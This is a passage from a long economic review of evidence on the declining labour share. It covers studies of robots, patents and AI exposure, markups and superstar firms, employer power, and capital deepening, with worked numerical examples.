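| | Graetz and Michaels | Acemoglu and Restrepo | Dauth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total jobs or hours | No clear change | Fall | No clear change |
| Who or what lost | Less-skilled workers' share of hours | Jobs in exposed areas, above all in manufacturing | Manufacturing jobs, offset by jobs in services |
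| Pay | Rises | Falls | Gains for managers, losses for many machine operators |
| Labour share | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome | Falls in exposed regions |

Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. Jeong and colleagues note that Graetz and Michaels focused on productivity rather than the labour share.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate that one more robot per thousand workers in the United States lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. If 60 percent of people have jobs, the wage bill falls by about 0.75 percent. With output unchanged, a labour share of 60 percent would then drop by 0.45 percentage points, and by more if robots raised output. American industry added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so robots alone explain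 only a small part of the national decline.

These figures already allow for the benefit that other areas get from cheaper goods. Comparing areas directly gives losses nearly twice as large. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to estimate the national effect from that comparison, so the national figures depend on the model as well as the data.

The studies' results differ partly because some compare areas and others compare industries. When a car plant automates and its former workers spend less in local shops, a comparison of areas counts the lost shop jobs, but a comparison of industries does not attribute them to the car industry. A comparison of areas also counts the new jobs that displaced workers find nearby. In Germany, growth in business services made up for the loss of factory jobs, while in the United States Acemoglu and Restrepo found no comparable offset.

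Labour market institutions probably matter too. German manufacturers rarely dismissed workers when they installed robots. Many workers changed occupation but stayed with the same employer, and factory jobs fell because firms hired fewer young people. Unions and works councils may have accepted weaker pay growth in return for this security, which would explain how German regions could keep their jobs while their labour share fell. The number of jobs is therefore a poor guide to how automation affects the labour share.

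Jeong and colleagues list several studies, including the German one, in which automation lowers the labour share. They also list two, by De Vries and colleagues (2020) and by Gregory and colleagues (2016), as finding that automation raises it, but these mainly examined employment and so are not strong evidence for that claim.

Jeong and colleagues jointly estimated the effects of robots and new human tasks on the labour share in manufacturing in nine European countries. They measured robots by the number in use, and new human tasks by how much work involves reasoning, memory and other mental skills. Robots lowered the labour share, but new human tasks raised it enough to offset most of the loss. If this is right, a study of robots alone overstates how much technology as a whole lowers the share.

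This evidence has clear limits. Mental effort is an indirect measure of new tasks, since old jobs such as accounting also require a lot of it. Fixed differences between countries, industries and years account for much of the fall in the labour share, which the model therefore leaves unexplained. The study's measure of the labour share also leaves out profit, because it divides pay by the combined cost of labour and capital. If a firm's value added of 100 consists of 60 in pay, 30 in capital costs and 10 in profit, its labour share is 60 percent, but the study's measure gives 66.7 percent. If profit rises to 19 while pay falls to 54 and capital costs to 27, the labour share drops to 54 percent, but the study's measure stays at 66.7 percent.

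### Patents and workers' earnings

Patents cover more kinds of technology than robots do, including software. Autor and Salomons counted patents by industry, but the counts did not show whether an invention replaced workers or helped them. Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller compared the text of important patents with descriptions of what people do in each occupation. They treat an occupation as exposed to a patent if the two texts describe similar activities.

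In a 2021 paper covering patents since 1850, they found that industries with more such innovation had higher output per hour but lower labour shares. Employment and wages also grew more slowly in the occupations exposed to it. The industry result agrees with Autor and Salomons's, although it is based on patents rather than TFP.

A 2023 study linked patents to the earnings records of individual Americans and distinguished technology that saves labour from technology that augments it. Labour-saving technology was followed by lower earnings and more job losses among all kinds of workers. Labour-augmenting technology was followed by higher employment and total wages in the occupation, but by lower earnings for many people already working in it, particularly older and highly paid workers. The study attributes these lower earnings to skills going out of date. For example, design software may reduce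 an experienced draughtsman's earnings even as the number of designers grows.

An occupation can therefore gain from a technology that hurts its current members, so economists can draw opposite conclusions about the same invention depending on whether they follow occupations or individual workers. Earnings records do not include workers' output, so the worker-level results cannot show what happened to the labour share. Patents also record inventions, which firms may adopt years later or never.

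### Firms that adopt robots and firms that do not

Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) identified 598 French manufacturers that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. These were about 1 percent of manufacturing firms but employed 20 percent of the sector's workers. Their labour shares fell, while their productivity and employment rose. Employment fell so much at competing firms that industries with more robot adoption lost jobs overall.

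Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka (2021) found a similar pattern in Spain. Output at firms that adopted robots rose by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employment by about 10 percent, while firms without robots lost jobs. Labour costs at the adopters grew more slowly than output.

An industry's labour share can fall steeply even while the firms that adopt robots add jobs. Suppose two firms each have a value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60, and only the first buys robots.

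| | Value added | Wage bill | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter, before | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Rival, before | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Adopter, after | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Rival, after | 70 | 42 | 60% |
| Industry, after | 220 | 117 | 53.2% |

If hourly pay does not change, hours rise 25 percent at the firm that adopts robots and fall 30 percent at its rival, and total hours in the industry fall 2.5 percent. A researcher who looked only at the adopter would conclude that robots create jobs. The industry's labour share falls by almost 7 points because the firm that automated also grew.

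These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of robots. A firm that expects demand to rise is more likely both to buy a robot and to hire people, so adopters might have grown faster than their rivals even without robots. This casts more doubt on the estimated gains in jobs and output than on the fall in the labour share, since higher demand alone would not obviously lower that share.

### AI and the labour share

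The most direct test of AI's effect over a long period uses European data. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, related the labour share of 273 regions to their stock of AI patents per worker between 2000 and 2017. They measured the labour share as employees' pay divided by value added, which averaged 52 percent, and controlled for output per worker, other patents, research spending and fixed capital.

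They report that each doubling of AI patents lowers the labour share by between 0.5 and 1.6 percent. These figures are too high because they were calculated as if a doubling raised the natural logarithm of patents by 1, when it raises it by 0.69. The estimates imply a fall of 0.35 to 1.1 percent, or about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points if the share starts at 52 percent.

Minniti and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points over the whole period. This total is less reliable than the underlying estimates, because the calculation multiplies a percentage response by the absolute change in patents per worker rather than by the percentage change. But a small total is plausible, because AI patents were rare in these years, with an average stock of 7.4 per million workers.

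AI differs from other technologies in their results. Regions with more patents in computing and telecommunications had higher labour shares, as did regions with more patents overall. This seems to contradict the American evidence on patents, but Kogan and colleagues examined the workers whose tasks an invention resembles, whereas regional patent counts show where the applicants are based. A region that invents software employs well-paid engineers, and the workers the software replaces may live elsewhere. The same problem affects the AI estimate, which may reflect the profits of firms that own AI patents more than the use of AI at work.

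Minniti and colleagues conclude that AI lowered the shares of income going to highly and moderately educated workers mainly by holding down their pay, since their share of employment did not change. This conclusion is tentative because they had no direct data on regional pay by education and estimated it from national pay in each industry and the regional mix of industries and workers. Their data also end before generative AI, which produces text, images and code.

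Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used records covering nearly all American employers and measured how exposed each industry in each state was to AI, based on its occupations before the pandemic. Oil companies in Texas, for instance, employ a different mix of occupations from those in Oklahoma, so their exposure differs. They compared more and less exposed industries, controlling for everything that affected a whole state or a whole national industry in a given year.

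In an account of the study for a general audience, Makridis and Johnston report the following effects of one standard deviation more exposure by 2024:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Output | +10% |
| Employment | +3.9% |
| Wage bill | +4.8% |

The wage bill grew slightly more than employment, so pay per worker rose by about 0.9 percent. In a separate estimate from census data, hourly wages rose by 1.0 to 1.1 percent. More exposure went with more jobs and slightly better pay, but output grew about twice as much as the wage bill.

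Makridis and Johnston's own figures imply a smaller fall in the labour share than the five percentage points they report. The ratio of pay to output drops by 4.7 percent (1.048 ÷ 1.10 = 0.953), which takes a labour share of 60 percent to 57.2, a fall of 2.8 points. The paper's abstract puts output growth at 7 percent instead of 10. With the same growth in the wage bill, that would reduce the fall to 1.2 points.

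Employment rose by about 4 percent where AI needs a person to work with it. Where AI can do tasks alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly. This fits the task model, in which workers benefit less from machines that take over their tasks than from tools they use. The employment gains were concentrated in states where workers changed jobs often.

Even a fall of 1 to 3 points would be large for a technology that businesses had used for only a few years. But this estimate, like those of Autor and Salomons, compares industries, so it does not measure the effect on the national labour share.

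The timing raises a further doubt, because the effects appear in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to earlier business tools, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers, but few firms used such tools in 2021, and the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists other ways exposed occupations differ from the rest, including suitability for remote work and overhiring during the pandemic. Makridis and Johnston's controls account for booms that affected a whole state or a whole industry nationally, but not for a boom in, say, Texan software firms that outpaced both the rest of Texas and software firms elsewhere.

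Evidence from individual firms is consistent with a fall in the labour share but does not establish one. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption raised output per worker in European firms by 4 percent without reducing employment, and that adopters paid higher wages. If pay per worker rose by only 2 percent alongside that gain, a labour share of 60 percent would fall to 58.8 percent. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from AI taking over tasks.

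### Jobs, pay and the recent fall

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

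A gap of this size matters a great deal to the people affected but would barely change the national labour share. If young workers in exposed jobs received 2 percent of all pay and lost 19 percent of that, with none of it going to other workers, the wage bill would fall by about 0.4 percent. With output unchanged, a labour share of 54 percent would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the study's researchers work, says the patterns are descriptive and not estimates of what AI caused. It also reports that firms have so far adjusted mainly by changing employment rather than base pay.

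Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on Danish workers' wages or hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation. Makridis and Johnston point out that this method misses effects on a whole industry or region. Pay may also be slower to change in Denmark because collective agreements cover about 82 percent of workers there, compared with about 12 percent in the United States.

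The fall in the American labour share since the pandemic is too broad to attribute easily to AI. Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei, in the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), found that the recent fall extends across many industries, whereas the fall between 1987 and 2011 came almost entirely from manufacturing and from trade, transport and utilities. They conclude that technological change played some role and that there is less evidence for a rise in market power on its own, though technology may have increased the power of some firms. Their conclusion concerns technology in general. To attribute part of the fall to AI, economists would need to show that labour shares fell more in the industries that adopted it most, and that these falls followed adoption and were larger than earlier trends would predict. Johnston and Makridis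 come closest to such a test, but they have only four years of data from before the effects appear, ending in 2020.

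## Firm-level evidence on market power

A firm with market power charges well above its costs, and a firm with power over its workers pays them less than they add to its revenue. Either kind of power can lower the labour share without new machines. Records of individual firms and factories show that business has moved towards producers that pay a small share of their value added to workers. Economists disagree about whether these producers owe their position to better technology, popular products or weak competition.

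### From the markup to the labour share

Suppose a firm has constant returns to scale, so every unit costs the same to make. Its markup on value added is then its value added divided by the combined cost of labour and capital, which gives:

labour share = labour's share of that cost ÷ markup

The table shows how the firm's value added is divided when labour makes up 70 percent of the cost. Pure profit is what remains after the firm has paid for labour and for the use of its capital, including the return investors require.

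| Share of value added | Markup of 1.10 | Markup of 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 63.6% | 58.3% |
| Capital | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| Pure profit | 9.1% | 16.7% |

A higher markup reduces the shares of labour and capital in the same proportion, whereas automation moves income from labour to capital. Capital's share should therefore help distinguish them, but it is hard to measure.

Most published estimates are markups on sales, which are smaller than markups on value added. A firm with sales of 100 that buys materials for 50 and spends 41.7 on labour and capital has a markup of 1.09 on sales (100 ÷ 91.7) but 1.20 on value added (50 ÷ 41.7). If materials stay at half of sales, a rise in the sales markup from 1.05 to 1.09 is enough to cause the fall in the table.

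A high markup also need not mean high profits. A software company may charge far more than one extra copy costs and still only break even, because it has to pay its programmers. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, give the general relation:

pure profit as a share of sales = 1 − (returns to scale ÷ markup)

Returns to scale here means average cost divided by the cost of one more unit. If fixed costs raise returns to scale and the markup by the same percentage, profit does not change. The programmers' salaries are also labour income, so a higher markup that pays for them need not lower the labour share.

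### Superstar firms

An industry's labour share can fall even if no firm's labour share does. Suppose one firm has a labour share of 40 percent, another has 70 percent, and each produces half of the industry's value added. The industry's labour share is 55 percent. If the first firm grows to produce 70 percent of the value added, the industry's labour share drops to 49 percent.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) finds this pattern in the US Economic Census, which surveys businesses every five years. The data cover 1982 to 2012 and six sectors that account for about 80 percent of employment and GDP. The table breaks down the fall in payroll's share of manufacturing value added, in percentage points.

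| | 1982–97 | 1997–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change within surviving firms | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| Shift among surviving firms | −8.2 | −4.9 |
| Firms that closed | −2.4 | −2.8 |
| New firms | +2.7 | +2.4 |
| Total | −10.4 | −5.7 |

The census does not record value added for each firm outside manufacturing, so Autor and colleagues used the ratio of payroll to sales. Shifts in sales among surviving firms lowered this ratio in all six sectors, while the average firm's own ratio rose in every sector except manufacturing. The largest firms' share of industry sales also grew, and labour shares fell most in the industries where this growth was greatest.

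The first row of the table weights all firms equally, so a small workshop counts as much as a car plant. When Autor and colleagues weighted firms by their initial size, falls within firms accounted for more of the overall decline, mainly because the largest firms' labour shares had dropped. The typical firm's labour share therefore held up, but it fell at many of the largest firms.

In the superstar-firm model, stronger competition can raise the average markup. When customers can compare prices more easily, every firm has to trim its markup, but customers also move to the most efficient firms, which have the lowest costs and the highest markups. This shift outweighs the trimming, and the average markup rises, only if a few firms are far more productive than the rest. Under the Pareto distribution, which economists commonly assume for firms' productivity, the two effects cancel exactly and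 the labour share does not change.

### Plants whose labour share falls as they grow

Kehrig and Vincent (2020) used census records of individual American factories in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*. Pay and benefits fell from 61 percent of manufacturing value added in 1967 to 41 percent in 2012, yet the median factory's labour share rose by about 3 percentage points. By 2012, factories with a labour share below 32 percent produced half of the sector's value added.

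Between 1982 and 2012, the combined labour share of plants that operated throughout the period fell by 22 percentage points. If each plant had kept its 1982 weight in the total and only its labour share had changed, the fall would have been 4 points. If each had kept its 1982 labour share and only its weight had changed, the combined share would have risen from 55 to 60 percent. Most of the fall therefore came from plants that grew while their own labour share was dropping.

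This fits the results of Autor and colleagues, whose figure for shifts among firms includes cases where a firm's size and labour share change together. But it contradicts the simplest version of the superstar-firm explanation, in which firms that already had low labour shares come to dominate their industries.

Plants in the bottom fifth of their industry by labour share differ from the rest in several ways:

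- Their value added per worker is about 2.8 times as high, but they pay about the same wages.
- They charge 21 percent more for the same narrowly defined product.
- Their labour share drops by 18 points relative to other plants over five years, then regains 15 points over the next five. Most leave the bottom fifth within that time. Different plants take turns at the bottom, so the total can keep falling.

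Kehrig and Vincent attribute the pattern to demand. A plant that grew because of better technology should cut its prices, but these plants raise theirs, as a firm might when its brand becomes popular.

The price evidence is more limited than the rest, covering about 4 percent of product records, mostly for uniform goods such as chemicals and metal sheets. Higher prices account for only about a third of the gap in sales per worker between plants with a low labour share and other plants, and for about half among plants with a labour share below 25 percent. The rest of the gap comes from greater physical output per worker, which technology could explain.

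### Estimates of markups

Accounts show prices and total costs but not the cost of one more unit, so economists have to infer the markup. The usual method relies on an input that the firm can adjust freely:

markup = output elasticity of the input ÷ the input's share of sales

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of the input. If 1 percent more materials raises output by 0.6 percent, and spending on materials equals half of sales, the markup is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2. The method requires no information about customers or competitors, but any error in the elasticity causes a proportional error in the markup.

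De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated markups for American listed companies, treating the direct cost of producing goods as the adjustable input. They found that the average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median did not change, so the rise came from increases at firms that already had high markups and from sales moving to those firms.

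Other economists have found much smaller increases in markups in similar data. James Traina added overheads such as marketing and management to the adjustable input. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Cody Tuttle estimated elasticities for narrower industries, which makes differences in technology less likely to be mistaken for differences in markups. Mert Demirer allowed for labour-augmenting technology. Fernald and colleagues collect these results, and the table also includes the recalculation by Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), from a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*.

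| Estimate | Period | Markup at start | Markup at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues, main estimate | 1980–2016 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| De Loecker and colleagues, overhead as a separate input | 1980–2016 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Traina, overhead in the adjustable input | 1950–2016 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Benkard and colleagues, all listed firms outside finance | mid-1980s–2016 | just under 1.30 | 1.35 |
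| Foster and colleagues, manufacturing, broad industries | 1977–2012 | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| Foster and colleagues, manufacturing, narrow industries | 1977–2012 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Demirer, manufacturing, standard technology | 1961–2018 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Demirer, manufacturing, labour-augmenting technology | 1961–2018 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

Benkard and colleagues kept the original method and changed only the sample. They found that the code behind the main estimate dropped 27 percent of the observations, mostly because companies had not reported overhead separately. The original article did not mention this restriction, and the calculation does not use overhead. Companies with missing overhead figures include Ford, Delta and Citigroup. With the dropped observations restored, almost all of the increase comes from finance, where the data count interest received as sales but usually leave interest paid out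 of costs.

De Loecker and his co-authors replied that outliers among drug companies drive the new result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and the result barely changed, which is a convincing answer. In their analysis, markups within firms fell on average, while sales still moved to firms with higher markups. This shift in sales is therefore much better established than a general rise in pricing power.

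Mastantuno (2024) calculated markups from cost accounts, without estimating a production function, and also found a rise in the United States. This reduces the concern about elasticities but leaves open which firms and costs to include.

The choice of input matters even more. In theory, every adjustable input should give the same markup. Devesh Raval found that in American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010, the markup nearly doubled when calculated from labour and halved when calculated from materials.

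Outsourcing could explain part of the contradiction. When a factory contracts out its cleaning, spending moves from labour to purchased inputs. The formula then gives a higher markup when calculated from labour and a lower one when calculated from purchased inputs, although neither prices nor costs have changed. Giannoni and Mertens (2019) avoided this problem in *Outsourcing, Markups and the Labor Share* by combining the two inputs. They found little sign that markups lowered the American labour share between 1997 and 2009. Markups may have mattered a great deal after that, especially in finance and technology, but a rise in capital intensity could also explain the same data.

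The highest markup estimates cannot describe the whole economy. Fernald and colleagues calculate that if purchased inputs are half of sales, an average markup of 1.6 on sales implies a markup of 4 on value added. With constant returns to scale, labour and capital together would then receive only a quarter of value added, but labour alone actually receives more than half.

Accounting for fixed costs resolves some of this conflict. De Loecker and colleagues found that overhead rose from 15 to 21 percent of total cost, and that pure profit rose from about 1 to 8 percent of sales. But even that increase in profit equals 14 percent of value added if purchased inputs are half of sales. With labour at 70 percent of cost, it would lower the labour share by almost 10 percentage points, well above the 6.3-point fall in the BLS measure that Elsby and colleagues examined. Evidently, either listed companies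 differ from the rest of the economy or the profit estimates are too high.

### Pure profits or missing capital

Simcha Barkai estimated profits without using markups. He estimated the cost of capital by multiplying the value of American companies' capital by the rate of return that investors require. Autor and colleagues report that he found capital's share of income had fallen as well as labour's, so the share of pure profit had risen. The markup formula predicts this result, which is hard to explain by machines replacing workers.

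Estimated profit depends heavily on the required return on capital. Take a company with value added of 100, a wage bill of 60 and capital worth 250. If the required return plus depreciation is 14 percent, capital costs 35 and profit is 5. If falling interest rates reduce that total to 12 percent, capital costs 30 and profit doubles to 10, even though the company has earned and paid the same amounts. Interest rates fell for most of the period since 1980, but the return that companies demand on a risky investment may have fallen much less.

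Some of the apparent profit may also be a return on capital that the accounts miss, such as brands, trained teams and ways of organising work. Comparing these explanations in 2019, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that unmeasured capital could plausibly account for all of the unexplained income in recent decades. But it would have had to make up more than half of the capital stock to do so in the 1960s, which they thought unlikely. They were also sceptical of the profit explanation, because Barkai's kind of calculation gives even higher profits in the 1960s and 1970s, when the labour share was not falling. They preferred a third explanation, that the true cost of capital differs from the one economists infer from bond yields.

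### Power over wages

An employer can pay workers less than they add to its revenue if they have few other places to go. Economists call this monopsony power, and they measure it by the markdown, which is the hourly wage divided by the revenue that one more hour brings in. The formula for the labour share becomes:

labour share = output elasticity of labour × markdown ÷ markup

With an elasticity of 0.7 and a markup of 1.10, the labour share is 63.6 percent if workers receive everything they add. If they receive 92 percent of it, the labour share is 58.3 percent, the same as if the markup rose to 1.20 and they still received all of it.

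*Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns?* (2025) estimates how markups and employer power affect the labour share of temporary factory workers in Indian carmaking. A 10 percent increase in the markup goes with a 3.5 percent fall in their labour share, and a 10 percent increase in employer power with a 15 percent fall. Employer power can therefore matter more than pricing power, but a study of one industry in India is limited evidence about the decline in rich countries.

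Kehrig and Vincent doubt that employer power explains the fall in the American labour share, because plants with low labour shares pay as well as nearby plants. But equal pay is weak evidence. Monopsony power is the gap between the wage and what the worker adds, so a plant that pays only the going rate may have a great deal of it if its workers add far more than others do. The higher prices at plants with low labour shares are better evidence that the gap comes from the product market.

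Economists have also used the gap between labour-based and materials-based markups to estimate employer power, since a wage markdown inflates only the labour-based measure, but Raval's American figures show that this is risky. The ratio between his two markups rose almost fourfold from 1970 to 2010. If employer power explained the entire rise, workers who were paid all they added in 1970 would have been paid only about a quarter of it by 2010. That is implausible, so outsourcing or labour-augmenting technology must account for much of the change.

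A related explanation is that workers have lost bargaining power. A union can win its members part of a firm's profit, so when unions weaken, more of the profit goes to the owners, even if prices and technology stay the same. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that this explains much of what other economists attribute to markups. They added up how much more Americans earned in unionised jobs, large firms and high-paying industries than similar workers elsewhere. As a share of corporate value added, this extra pay had roughly halved since the early 1980s.

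In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein (2026) observes that low unemployment usually let workers push up their share of income before about 2000, but that the share has recently fallen even while unemployment was low. This suggests that a tight labour market no longer gives workers as much leverage, though other forces could also be lowering the share.

Autor and colleagues object to the bargaining explanation because labour shares have fallen in countries with very different unions and labour laws. A general loss of bargaining power should also lower the labour share of the typical firm, but in American data that share held steady or rose. The bargaining explanation can still hold if workers lost most at large firms, where there was more profit to share.

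### Technology or weak competition

Autor and colleagues think technology is a more likely reason than weaker competition for the growth of dominant firms. Industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in patents, output per worker and TFP. Weaker competition would not obviously make productivity grow faster. Large firms also became more dominant in Europe, where competition authorities had grown stricter.

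Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who blame weak antitrust enforcement in the United States, reported with Robin Döttling that concentration fell in Europe. OECD researchers traced that result to a company database that covered more small firms over time, which made large firms' share of sales appear to fall. With fuller data, they found that the top tenth of firms increased its share of sales by 2 to 3 percentage points between 2001 and 2012.

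A firm can also win its market through innovation and then keep rivals out. Autor and colleagues measured how quickly other inventors built on an industry's patents. Concentration rose 3.3 points more in industries where the share of citations made within five years was 10 points lower. Leading firms may therefore have become better at protecting their ideas, in which case technology and weak competition are parts of the same explanation.

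Miller's *Rising Market Power*, a survey of detailed single-industry studies, attributes most long-run changes to technology. Baker and Scott Morton dispute this reading and maintain that the evidence as a whole still shows growing market power in the United States.

### Large firms automate first

Hubmer and Restrepo (2023) show in *Not a Typical Firm* that automation could have caused the fall in the labour share even though the typical firm's labour share has not fallen. To automate welding, a carmaker has to buy robots and also pay engineers to redesign the production line. The engineering costs about the same whether the line makes ten thousand cars or a million, so only large firms find automation worthwhile.

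In their model, cheaper machines lead large firms to automate more tasks, which lowers their labour shares. The median firm keeps its existing methods, in which capital and labour are complements, so cheaper machines raise its labour share slightly. The model reproduces the main firm-level facts without an increase in market power.

American survey data support the assumption that larger firms are more likely to automate. Between 2016 and 2018, the largest 1 percent of firms in an industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms just above the median, and three times as likely to use robots. Hubmer and Restrepo also estimate that 1 percent more capital raised output at the largest listed manufacturers by 0.11 percent in 1960–79 and by 0.31 percent in 2000–16. This effect changed much less at smaller firms.

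This change in technology can look like a rise in markups. With constant returns, the elasticity of output with respect to all other inputs at the largest manufacturers must have fallen from 0.89 to 0.69. If the true markup stays at 1.10, spending on those inputs falls from 81 to 63 percent of sales. A researcher who still uses the old elasticity of 0.89 would calculate a markup of 1.42 and conclude that market power had risen sharply.

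Hubmer and Restrepo find that cheaper capital explains most of the fall in the labour share in manufacturing, while the shift of sales to high-markup firms played a larger part in retail. Their model contains only these two forces, so it attributes the whole decline to them, including any part caused by employer power or offshoring.

### How markups distort measured TFP

Market power also affects the productivity figures behind the industry evidence. With constant returns to scale, calculations of TFP growth should weight each input by its share of cost. Statisticians usually use shares of value added instead, which differ from cost shares when firms earn pure profits.

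Suppose real value added grows 3 log points a year, hours grow 1 and capital grows 4. The markup is 1.20 and labour makes up 70 percent of cost, as in the first table.

| Weights on hours and capital | Measured TFP growth (log points) |
|---|---|
| Shares of cost (70% and 30%) | 1.10 |
| Shares of value added, with profit counted as capital income (58.3% and 41.7%) | 0.75 |
| Shares of value added, with profit left out (58.3% and 25%) | 1.42 |

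The same markup can therefore make TFP growth look too slow or too fast, depending on how the accounts classify profit. EU KLEMS, the database that Autor and Salomons used, counts all non-labour income as capital income. With this method, measured TFP growth would be 0.91 log points at a markup of 1.10. Raising the markup to 1.20 would lower measured growth by 0.16 points while technology stays the same.

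In this example, a rising markup lowers both the labour share and measured TFP growth. Autor and Salomons found the opposite pattern, in which labour shares fell where TFP grew faster. As long as capital grows faster than hours, this bias would hide their result and could not have created it.

The movement of sales between firms is a bigger problem for their interpretation. When an efficient firm with a high markup takes customers from its rivals, the industry's TFP rises and its labour share falls, even if no firm has automated anything. In American manufacturing, Autor and colleagues found the same relation that Autor and Salomons found across countries. When an industry's TFP grew 10 log points more over five years, its labour share fell by about 0.8 percentage points more. Automation and a shift of sales to superstar firms would both produce this correlation, so telling them apart requires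 data on which firms automated and whether their labour shares fell before or after they gained customers.

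## Capital deepening and cheaper machines

Firms may use more capital per worker because machines have become cheaper, or because people have saved more, leaving more money to invest. This capital deepening lowers the labour share only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above one.

Suppose the cost of using a machine falls 10 percent relative to the cost of hiring a worker. If σ is 1.25, firms use about 12.5 percent more capital per worker, so their spending on capital rises by about 2.5 percent relative to their spending on labour. If σ is 0.6, they use only 6 percent more capital per worker, so their relative spending on capital falls by about 4 percent and the labour share rises.

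### The falling price of investment goods

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013) make the best-known case for this explanation in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*. They measured the labour share of corporations, dividing employees' pay by corporate value added, which avoids having to split self-employed people's income between labour and capital. Across 59 countries combined, this share fell from about 64 percent in 1975 to about 59 percent in 2012. Over the same period, investment goods such as machines and computers became about 25 percent cheaper relative to consumer goods. Their relative price fell by about 2 log points a decade before 1980 and by nearly 10 log points a decade afterwards.

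To estimate σ, Karabarbounis and Neiman compared long-run trends across countries:

[labour share ÷ (1 − labour share)] × percentage change in labour share = constant + (σ − 1) × percentage change in relative price of investment goods + error

The constant absorbs any change in labour shares common to all countries, so the worldwide fall to be explained does not affect the estimate of σ. If labour shares had fallen just as much in countries where investment goods stayed expensive, the estimate would have been one.

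Labour shares fell further where investment goods became cheaper. The preferred estimate of σ is 1.25, with a 90 percent range of 1.11 to 1.38, and estimates from other data run from 1.17 to 1.49. If the labour share starts at 60 percent and the price of investment goods falls by 25 percent, the equation gives a drop of 2.5 percentage points in the labour share. The full model gives a drop of 2.6 points, about half of the worldwide decline.

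Karabarbounis and Neiman found that markups had also risen, and that this could account for much of the fall in the labour share that cheaper machines did not explain. In their model, cheaper machines make the average household much better off, whereas a rise in markups that lowers the labour share by the same amount makes the household slightly worse off.

However, when Karabarbounis and Neiman used labour shares for whole economies instead of corporations, the relation was no longer statistically significant. They reasonably consider the corporate figures more comparable across countries, but the result still depends on this way of measuring the share.

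Grossman and Oberfield (2022) give two further reasons for caution in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*. Many countries import most of their machinery, so opening to trade makes capital cheaper and may also change the demand for labour in other ways. Investment goods were also becoming cheaper, though more slowly, between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the labour share was stable.

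Another problem is that the cost of using a machine depends on the interest rate as well as the machine's price. A machine that costs $1,000 and loses 10 percent of its value a year costs $150 a year to use if the interest rate is 5 percent. If its price falls to $900 while the interest rate rises to 7 percent, it costs $153. Karabarbounis and Neiman assumed that the required return in each country stayed constant, so they would count this machine as cheaper to use. Glover and Short (2019) estimate that σ is close to one or below and conclude that capital deepening cannot explain the global decline. According to Grossman and Oberfield, the link between investment prices and labour shares disappears when Glover and Short either allow for interest rates or change the rules for selecting data.

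### Piketty's version and the problem of depreciation

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), the French economist Thomas Piketty starts from saving. If a country saves a fraction s of its income Y each year, its capital K grows by s × Y. Capital keeps pace with an economy growing at rate g only when s × Y = g × K, so in the long run:

K ÷ Y = s ÷ g

With a saving rate of 12 percent, capital settles at four years' income if the economy grows 3 percent a year and at eight years' income if it grows 1.5 percent. Slower growth therefore leads to more capital relative to income. What happens to capital's share depends on σ:

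percentage change in capital's share = (1 − 1/σ) × percentage change in K ÷ Y

If σ is 1.5, doubling the ratio of capital to output raises capital's share from 30 to about 38 percent. If σ is 0.6, the same doubling cuts it to about 19 percent, because the return on capital falls by more than half. As Lawrence recounts, Piketty and Gabriel Zucman put σ between 1.3 and 1.6 because capital's share and the ratio of wealth to income had both risen in seven countries since 1970.

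Piketty measures income and returns after depreciation, but most published estimates of σ are for output before depreciation. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, shows that this matters a great deal. The two elasticities are linked by:

net σ = gross σ × (capital's net share ÷ capital's gross share)

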